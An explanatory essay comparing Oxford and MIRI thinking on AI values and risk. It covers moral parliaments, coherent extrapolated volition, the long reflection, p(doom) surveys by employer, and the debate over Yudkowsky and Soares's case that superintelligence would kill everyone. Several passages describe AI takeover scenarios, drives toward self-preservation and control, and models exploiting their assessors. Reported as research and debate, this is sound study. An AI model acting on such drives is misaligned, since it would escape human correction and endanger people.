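Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest rules for this imagined parliament in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make deals with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never do.

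Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. In her parliament of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about animals such as pigs but not about clams, 10 care about clams too, and 20 forbid pork. Under her favourite theory, she should choose the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The lentil curry is few delegates' first choice, but none of them strongly objects to it, and Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on it.

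A fanatical theory can't gain delegates by assigning infinite importance to every vote. But this protection makes the parliament less sensitive to stakes. In the earlier example, theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40, so if the choice between A and B is the only vote, A wins. Theory 2's delegates can get B only by conceding another decision that matters more to theory 1's delegates.

The parliament therefore works best when it considers many decisions together. If it takes them one at a time, it can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. But if it takes all the decisions of a lifetime at once, nobody can work out what it would do. Its rankings can also be circular, because three equally likely theories may rank three options so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Newberry and Ord think this is almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.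 They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent from one choice to the next.

Some LessWrong readers also took up the idea and tried to work out the mathematics together in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought the philosophers had missed a central problem. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, he pointed to his earlier question of whether the astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about. Delegates who bargained before anyone knew the size of the universe might agree to follow theories favouring vast populations if it turned out to be huge, and other theories if it turned out to be small. Whether to keep that bargain after learning the size is much the same question as whether the man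 should take the box with the bomb.

The parliament and the weighted sum both start from one person's credences. An AI that served everyone would need credences from somewhere. If a developer gave it a list of theories, it would give no weight to any theory missing from the list.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky objects to lists for this reason in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He pictures human motivation as the sum of, say, 245 parts. Even if ten commandments captured ten of them, an AI following those commandments would ignore the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their freedom.

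Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that human value is complex, meaning that no short rule generates everything people care about. He also claims that it is fragile, so leaving out one part can ruin nearly all the rest. In his example, an AI with every human value except boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever.

The danger comes from how hard an AI optimises, not from the complexity of human values alone. If value is a sum of many parts, an AI that got ten of them right would still deliver those ten. But an AI that pushes those ten as high as they will go will sacrifice any amount of the others for a tiny gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion by modelling the future's value as several factors multiplied together, but they worry about people misjudging what is good, whereas Yudkowsky worried about a machine that lacks most human motives.

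Yudkowsky's solution is to base the AI's goals on what people want instead of on principles. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his request but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition. The AI extrapolates it by working out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further alongside other people. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred and would later be horrified at what he had wanted, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

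The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where those wishes agree. Strength would count as well as numbers, so a firm, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Yudkowsky includes everyone because he thinks the people who happen to write the first superintelligence have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. If al-Qaeda programmers were building one and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, he would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to consult the whole world. He thinks they would give him the same advice. In a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) later argued for this approach over programming in any particular moral theory.

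The extrapolation is only meant as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite the procedure, or replace the AI with something else entirely. (LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately. The original passage says that his essay was obsolete, because he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a nice one. He did add that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.)

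### If people's wishes don't converge

Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open, rather than force an agreement, where people's extrapolated wishes differ or can't be predicted. If the whole result is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely. The AI may also find that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense. The programmers could then try a slightly different definition of wanting, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, since people who kept trying definitions would end up choosing the outcome they liked.

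He expects more agreement than present politics suggests. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which the extrapolation would correct. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

A participant in an early discussion was uncomfortable that a majority could overrule everyone else. Yudkowsky conceded that this could happen. If 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might deny the other 20% a say, or let anyone with a computer create minds and torture them. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because it would impose the programmers' morality on humanity, and if he listed ten rights he would "get at least three Wrong".

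Yudkowsky suggested that there might be a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can answer only yes or no. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the judge would have to tell moral progress from moral disaster when both look shocking. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800.

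Animals have no vote in the original procedure either, though extrapolated humans could choose to give them one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* notes that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and argues that most moral views should see today's world as a catastrophic loss compared with what was possible. Yudkowsky can answer that this complaint also comes from human moral views, so extrapolation might well act on it, depending on how many people come to agree.

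A safe shutdown also leaves everyone else free to build a superintelligence. The plan works only if its developers are first, and far enough ahead that others would not overtake them after a failure.

Yudkowsky thought the choice of an AI's values mattered less than the technical problem of giving it any stable goal at all. He compared arguing about its values to planning the victory party before winning the battle. On his mailing list, people had to donate to his institute before they could speculate about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours, and $1,000 bought a pass until the singularity.

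### The long reflection and viatopia

At Oxford, asking what people would want after more thought led to proposals that people do that thinking themselves. *Moral Uncertainty* gives part of the reason, because it treats moral knowledge as worth spending resources to gain.

MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million. Spending it on malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. She could instead fund campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that this has no moral value, but gives a 1% chance to the view that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is true, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Their expected value is 38,000 years, so on her current beliefs she should choose the nets. But she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of her budget to find out for certain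 which view is right, because she could fund the campaigns if the 1% view proved true.

Moral research can't make her certain. If the weight of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, finding out what it favours is worth 18.5% of her budget. At 75% it is worth 2.9%, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because no result would change her decision. The case for reflection therefore depends heavily on how reliable moral philosophy is. The book ends more hopefully, arguing that every past generation committed terrible wrongs because of false moral views, and that humanity's greatest priority may be to work out what matters most.

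The long reflection would give a whole civilisation time to work through its moral uncertainty. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the idea, which he and Ord have promoted, as a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what the most flourishing society would be. *Quotes about the long reflection* mentions thousands of years and suggests that such a period might be warranted before an irreversible step like spreading to the stars.

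Viatopia is MacAskill's name for a society on track for a near-best future, and the long reflection is one form it could take. He compares it to a good education, which is useful to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal that later generations usually find appalling, and with solving urgent problems one by one, which gives little guidance when many arrive at once. Material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe would help a society whatever it was aiming for. He adds conditions that would help it choose well, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win.

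| | Extrapolation by an AI | Long reflection | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reflects | The AI, using a model of everyone alive | People themselves, perhaps with improved minds | People and their institutions |
| When | Before the AI acts on the result | Once the world is safe, perhaps for thousands of years | During the transition to superintelligence and after it |
| What stays reversible | The AI's own design, if extrapolated humanity wants to change it | Large steps such as settling other stars | As wide a range of futures as possible |

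By the arithmetic in Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste, ten thousand years of reflection would take up only 0.001% of a future that lasts a billion years. The delay would still be a loss for people alive now, who would miss what comes after it.

Enforcing the delay is harder to justify. One company or country that sent probes to other galaxies early could settle the matter for everyone, so somebody needs the power to stop it. Whoever has that power may not want to give it up. This puts two of MacAskill's conditions for viatopia in tension, keeping many futures possible and making its structures hard to overturn.

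Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that new global institutions should be explicitly temporary. Expiry dates help, but people who want to keep running an institution can vote to renew it. The paper also recommends preventing autocracy, putting off decisions about space, and slowing the intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities would increase extremely fast.

Extrapolation by an AI is closer to these proposals than it first appears. Yudkowsky hoped it would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and that something like direct voting would follow once people were wise enough. He didn't want the AI to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he thought they should invent their own philosophies. The AI would reflect enough to handle the emergency and leave much of the remaining reflection to people.

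### Where the two approaches disagree

Some of this closeness comes from the two groups borrowing from each other. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length as a way to choose an AI's goals without first settling ethics. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he took part in the seminars for that book in 2012 and 2013. MIRI, in turn, cited an Oxford thesis in its 2014 research agenda, and that thesis became the basis for much of *Moral Uncertainty*.

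The two sides differ over moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is right, all of humanity could reflect carefully, reach agreement and still be wrong. Yudkowsky finds it hard to make sense of that worry. When people object that humans are too rotten to be worth extrapolating, he asks what they are comparing humans with, since any better standard came from a human brain. He thinks a single unifying moral theory is unlikely to exist, so people will have to find the answer partly by deciding on it. If some argument would persuade every open-minded person, he expects the extrapolation to find it.

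MacAskill and colleagues write as though one moral theory is correct and people don't yet know which, as with the digit of pi. They also argue that non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs, have great difficulty explaining moral uncertainty. But when they discuss moral information, they try not to take a position on what makes a moral claim true. A realist who trusts reflection to find the truth could support either the long reflection or Yudkowsky's plan.

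Moral realism makes a practical difference only if careful reflection leads people away from the moral truth. Bostrom considered that case in *Superintelligence*. One of his alternatives was to have the AI do whatever is morally right, which could go badly for humans if morality requires a great sacrifice from them. Another was to have it follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, using Yudkowsky's procedure, but limit it to morally permissible acts, a restriction that only a realist would think necessary.

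A more practical disagreement is about how far people's views would converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little agreement and rely more on trade, and a parliament is also designed for members who never agree. Yudkowsky's plan needs agreement before the AI does anything ambitious. If they are right that agreement is scarce and that the best futures are a narrow target, his AI would prevent disasters and do little else. That would be a good result for someone whose main worry is extinction, but a poor one for someone who thinks a surviving future is likely to be worth a tenth of what it could be. (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about requiring so much agreement, because it could make his original design too hard to replace.)

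The two proposals also rely on different people and institutions. Viatopia needs courts, governments and public debate to work well through the fastest change in history and then to postpone irreversible decisions for a long time. Yudkowsky expected political argument to distract people from the technical work, and wanted a procedure that no faction could steer. But his plan relies on one small group of programmers to define what wanting means, build the system correctly and decide when to switch it on. If they make a mistake that the Last Judge misses, there may be no institution left with the power to correct it.

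## How likely researchers at each institute think catastrophe is

MacAskill's case for putting flourishing before survival holds at a 20% risk of catastrophe but not at 95%. Many respondents to a May 2021 survey named their employer, so the results give some idea of whether estimates by researchers in Oxford and at MIRI are that far apart.

### The survey of 2021

Bensinger, who was on MIRI's staff, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). The recipients were at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI.

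Both questions were about how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable overall than it might have been. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in question 1 and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in question 2.

Question 1 compares our future with that of a world that made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. So someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a low answer to question 1, because no amount of research would have helped, and a high answer to question 2.

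The overall medians were 20% and 30%. Bensinger published the individual answers without names and left the analysis to others. The medians by institute below are calculated from those answers, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets.

| Employer | People | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 10 | 10% (8–50%) | 15% (10–56%) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% (2–25%) | 26% (2–30%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% (5–25%) | 42.5% (6–50%) |
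| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 10% and 68% | 15% and 63% |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% (26–98%) | 70% (66–98%) |
| None given | 16 | 20% (3–92%) | 35% (3–95%) |

(One more person named no employer and gave ranges instead of single numbers.)

MIRI is the outlier. On question 1, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy are both within eight percentage points of FHI. On question 2, OpenAI is much closer to FHI than to MIRI, while Open Philanthropy is exactly halfway between them. The two Berkeley academics disagreed too much with each other to be grouped with either FHI or MIRI.

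The MIRI sample is only five people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain their answers. On question 2, all five gave a higher figure than any of the other 22 people who named an employer. If employers made no difference, the probability of that would be about one in 80,000. The groups overlap on question 1, where one MIRI researcher answered 26% and two people at FHI answered 48% and 50%.

Self-selection is a more serious problem, because more than 70 of the recipients never replied and worried people may have been more willing to answer. The respondents who named no employer could also affect the comparison between institutes, since five of them gave 60% or more on question 1. But even if all five worked at FHI, its median on that question would rise only to 20%.

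Bensinger also warned that respondents might have been influenced by knowing that the person asking worked at MIRI and had a high estimate of the risk. Any such influence was limited. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like question 1. Among the technical and strategy researchers who named one of those employers, 58% did, though Bensinger thought the field had partly changed since the prediction.

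Several respondents objected to the wording. One didn't know whether "drastically less" covered a wonderful future that could have been far better still, and tried to give an answer between the two readings. The same ambiguity makes it hard to put a p(doom) into MacAskill's formula. Someone at FHI who answered 50% to question 2 thought a narrower reading would bring that down to about 15%. Another FHI respondent answered 56% but would have said 38% on a literal reading. At MIRI, someone who answered 96% would have said about 85% if the question left out developers who didn't care what their systems did. Changing all three answers leaves FHI's median at 15% and MIRI's at 70%, so the gap between the two doesn't depend on these readings.

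### A lower estimate from 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran a similar survey in August 2020. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

These figures should have been higher than the answers to Bensinger's second question, which covered only misaligned AI. The definition here also included wars that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently short of its potential. Yet Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

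The results differ partly because fewer people from MIRI took part in the earlier survey. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked there, compared with five of 27 in 2021. If we leave out MIRI and everyone who named no employer, Bensinger's mean falls to 28%, fairly close to the 2020 mean. The median falls only to 26%, still more than twice the 2020 median.

The format of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Bensinger let people write in any number, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents can take a list like that as a sign that low answers are normal. The wording may also matter, because "existential catastrophe" may sound more extreme than a description of a future drastically worse than it could have been, and some people may have read it to mean extinction. The two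 surveys also went to different organisations. The 2020 survey included several smaller policy and forecasting groups but left out OpenAI and DeepMind.

The 2020 respondents also had to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and say how likely each of several causes was:

- a single hostile system that rapidly becomes able to take over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- many systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence
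- systems that pursue easily measured goals, so that people gradually lose some of their influence over the future
- a war between humans that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse
- anything else

The medians for the five named causes were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "anything else" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians don't mean that respondents agreed the causes were about equally likely. Each cause had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and nearly everyone gave at least one cause 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

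Even among people who worked on AI risk, 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave Bostrom's scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt the argument, or to think that something else would go wrong first.

### Surveys since then

No later survey seems to have published p(doom) figures by employer or location, so the comparison between FHI and MIRI can't be updated directly.

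The closest recent equivalent was a survey of people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, 59 of them estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. One person put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

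This 25% and the 10% of 2020 came from different people answering different questions, so the difference doesn't show that researchers have become more worried. A critic of the summit survey complained that the guests mostly shared the outlook of effective altruism, of Constellation in Berkeley and of Trajan House, an office building in Oxford. An organiser thought this was a fair description of an event about existential risk. Someone else listed five groups with other views, including the one around MIRI, and an attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. The survey is therefore better evidence about the network that joins Oxford to much of Berkeley than about differences within it. The critic evidently saw that network as a single group, with MIRI mostly outside it.

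Surveys of AI researchers in general give lower figures. The largest, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at about 5%, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some researchers' concern that the results were biased towards alarm, and notes that Open Philanthropy had partly funded AI Impacts.

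By November 2026, opinion in the wider field had shifted, at least on what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can want this without a high p(doom), for instance because they worry about jobs or misuse.

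Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, while the other treats it as an agent that will develop drives towards control and self-preservation. Safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, giving it an average of 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.9 from academics.

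Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave the experts a short text about AI to read, their opinions hardly changed. Only about a tenth of the experts who replied were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

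Unfamiliarity certainly can't explain the gap between FHI and MIRI, since researchers at both helped to develop the arguments.

### Named estimates

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, Ord gave Oxford's best-known estimate, a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. AI was the largest single risk on his list, ahead of pandemics at 1 in 30. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he warned readers the figures were meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

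Four years later, Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the news about AI was mixed. Language models weren't inherently agents, so the classic scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom no longer applied directly, and the models had been trained on an enormous amount of text about human values. Governments had also begun to take the risk seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing each other. He concluded that none of his estimates had changed much.

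If his 10% is correct only to the nearest factor of ten, it covers everything from about 3% to 32%. The median answers from FHI and OpenAI in 2021 fall within that range, as does the summit's 25%, but MIRI's don't.

Some of the reasons for optimism have since weakened. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord says that training language models with rewards has made them more like agents again, and that some models now reason about how to exploit the people assessing them. He calls the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", though he still thinks aligning AI might turn out not to be very hard.

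The figures from the Bay Area vary far more. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, the former MIRI researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave about 35% for an AI takeover within ten years in a discussion of the summit survey. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic.

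| Person | Circle | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Oxford | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A century from 2020 |
| Hubinger | Bay Area (Anthropic) | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Amodei | Bay Area (Anthropic) | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |
| Shlegeris | Bay Area (Redwood) | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years |
| Yudkowsky | Bay Area (MIRI) | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is talking to | Not stated |

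These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they need converting before they can be compared. Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35%, and he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. That makes the chance of a takeover in that period that ends in extinction about 9%, slightly below Hubinger's estimate. Ord's 10% covers a century and includes catastrophes that people survive, so on a like-for-like basis both Hubinger and Shlegeris are more pessimistic than he was in 2020. All three are much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

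Well-known people outside both circles differ just as much. According to Axios, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk puts it at around 20%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, says 99.99%, though Field quotes him at 99%, which would make survival a hundred times as likely.

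### Objections to the number

Hubinger's post brought p(doom) to a much larger audience, some of whom thought it was a bad statistic. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says that giving a p(doom) is making up a number to avoid keeping track of a complicated question. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the figure and that it makes a wild claim seem authoritative. Hinton gives a figure himself, but agrees that anyone who does so is making a wild guess.

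Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, but a survey of p(doom) can still measure what people believe, even if their beliefs are badly founded. The figures get distorted as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

Yudkowsky has other reasons for wanting people to stop quoting p(doom), which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) reproduces. The risk depends on what people do, so he thinks a useful figure would have to be conditional on some course of action. People with the same number can also expect very different things to happen, as the 2020 respondents did when they ranked the causes. Most people have no training in turning their beliefs into probabilities, and forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. Finally, he thinks p(doom) has become something like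 a star sign, which people swap at parties to show what sort of person they are.

The respondent who gave only ranges in 2021, 10% to 50% and 10% to 90%, similarly found the estimates unstable and felt that "something pathological" happened when trying to answer. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda also declines to give a figure because he isn't confident in it and thinks asking for one on the spot makes such numbers seem more important than they are.

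Yudkowsky's objection seems inconsistent with the 99.5% figure he gave a journalist, though he distinguishes between giving an absolute figure and trying to improve the odds. In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", he urged people to measure their work by how much it raised the log-odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.5% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. When a reader blamed the essay for making p(doom) popular, Yudkowsky answered that he had never stated an absolute number in it.

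Other readers defended the measure. One thought it reasonable to ask people how likely they think an AI takeover is, especially someone with views as strong as Yudkowsky's, and found conditional probabilities useful for deciding which scenarios to work on. Another pointed out that people can use numbers to check whether their beliefs are consistent, for instance by comparing their overall p(doom) with their p(doom) if superintelligence arrives.

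The post's author suggested asking researchers separately how likely catastrophe is if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and how likely it is all things considered. Separate answers would help readers interpret MIRI's high estimates in 2021, which could reflect pessimism about the technical problem, about how people will handle it, or both. One reader objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first estimate could greatly overstate the danger.

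Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Readers found this hard to answer too, because it isn't clear whose policy he means and most policies reduce a risk without removing it. But the answers can show agreement on policy that the percentages don't. In July 2026 Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence, which is close to what MIRI wants, despite the gap between the estimates of 10% and 99.5%.

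## The case for near-certain catastrophe and the replies to it

Yudkowsky gives his reasons for near-certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers that he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They don't forecast a date, and they weren't worried about any AI system that existed when they wrote.

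### The argument

They don't number their premises, but the argument that Kraus (2025) summarises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read off from those numbers how it will behave.
2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. Yudkowsky and Soares mean "want" in the sense in which a chess engine wants to win, because it protects its queen and lays traps.
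3. Training doesn't fix what the system wants. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, and they ended up craving ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up with strange drives that only happened to produce helpful behaviour during training.
4. A world full of flourishing people is very unlikely to be the best way to satisfy such drives. A superintelligence would have better uses for the Earth, even if it had nothing against humans.
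5. Developers can safely test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on the first AI that could.
6. If a superintelligence came into conflict with humanity, it would win.

### Why "nearly certain" and not just "possible"

In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the conclusion, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". Much of the dispute is about whether the outcome is near-certain or only probable.

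If training misses its target, an AI's goals will be somewhat wrong, but engineers often notice and fix things that are somewhat wrong. The near-certainty comes mainly from the testing gap in premise 5, which means nobody gets to learn from the failure that matters most. Suppose each attempt to align a superintelligence has a 90% chance of failing. If people get only one attempt, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. If they could survive each failure and try again, the chance that every attempt failed would be 35% after ten attempts and 12% after twenty.

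This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny. They think the failures would have a common cause, that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems, so twenty attempts on weak AIs might teach people little about a strong one. They compare relying on those attempts to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

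Part of premise 5 is hard to dispute. Nobody can give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world, watch it succeed, and then correct it. The dispute is over how much people can learn about powerful AIs by studying weaker ones. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp difference between the two. The Mars comparison is also less discouraging than it sounds. The first Soviet lander to reach Mars crashed, but NASA's first, Viking 1, worked even though engineers could test it only on Earth. A defender of the book can reply that those engineers understood the physics, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory.

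The other premises have to be nearly certain too. If all six were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.8% for the conclusion to reach 99%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, similarly objected that the book's takeover story depends on a series of unlikely events. Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the story has backup plans and could still succeed if many of its steps failed. That answers Marcus's objection to the story, but backup plans make no difference if the AI never wanted to take over.

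### Garfinkel's scrutiny of the classic arguments

Five years before the book, Garfinkel explained in an interview on the Future of Humanity Institute's website why he had come to doubt the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which he had found quite convincing at first.

Garfinkel doubted that a single system would suddenly leap far ahead of everything else, as often happens in the classic stories. He thought it more likely that AIs would take over human tasks a few at a time. By the time one system could do everything a person can, the world might already be full of systems that were superhuman at something. Developers would then see minor versions of any basic safety problem before a disastrous one. MIRI replies that early warnings help only if people act on them and understand the cause, and that companies tend to patch each fault until the complaints stop.

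He also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Nobody can write down exactly how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, yet machine learning produces systems that do both. The usual reply is that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. Yudkowsky has also moved away from the version of the argument that Garfinkel criticised. In a comment that Rob Bensinger of MIRI published, Yudkowsky explains that the book makes little use of his old claim that human value is fragile, because he doesn't expect current methods to produce an AI whose values are almost right. He used to imagine an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom. He now expects one that has learned rough versions of a few human values, which will stop matching the real ones as soon as it has more options.

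Garfinkel's most original objection is to a common argument for instrumental convergence. The argument is that most possible goals would give an AI a reason to do harmful things, such as seizing power, so the AI we build will probably have such a goal. But a plane with 100 windows that open has about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed windows, and only one with all of them closed. Nobody concludes that planes will fly with their windows open, because the people who build planes don't pick combinations at random. The likelihood of harm depends on whether the process that produces a technology favours the harmless versions.

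Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and reply that training favours good performance in training, which many different sets of drives would produce equally well. An open window is obvious on a plane's first flight, but a drive that makes no difference until the AI has real power is not. Garfinkel's objection is therefore strong against an argument that only counts possible goals, but weaker against one that gives a separate reason to think tests will miss the dangerous ones.

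More generally, Garfinkel thought the classic arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on toy examples. He later pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that people in the field worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Suppose they give each strange new danger a 10% chance of being catastrophic. If they could study every one until they knew the answer, they should expect to dismiss nine out of ten. Dangers that nobody can study properly stay at 10%, so they end up at the top of the list. MIRI instead sees this ignorance as a reason to worry more, since people who don't understand a machine are less likely to make it safe.

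Garfinkel still supported the growth of AI safety research and thought it looked like a better area to work in than most.

### Thorstad on runaway growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2022 GPI working paper, Thorstad disputes the most common explanation for a sudden jump, which is that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than humans. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Bottlenecks also limit the speed of research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, research would still go only ten times as fast, because the last tenth would take as long as before. Performance at tasks like chess and weather forecasting has also improved much more slowly than the computing power used for them.

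Whether growth explodes depends on how quickly the work gets harder compared with how quickly AI gets better at doing it. Suppose that every time an AI's research ability doubles, research goes twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and progress keeps speeding up. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down.

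Thorstad cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. That increase is spread over roughly twenty doublings, so each took only about 15% more effort than the one before. Returns that diminish so slowly wouldn't prevent an explosion by themselves, so Thorstad's case depends more on his claim that doubling the hardware falls far short of doubling the intelligence.

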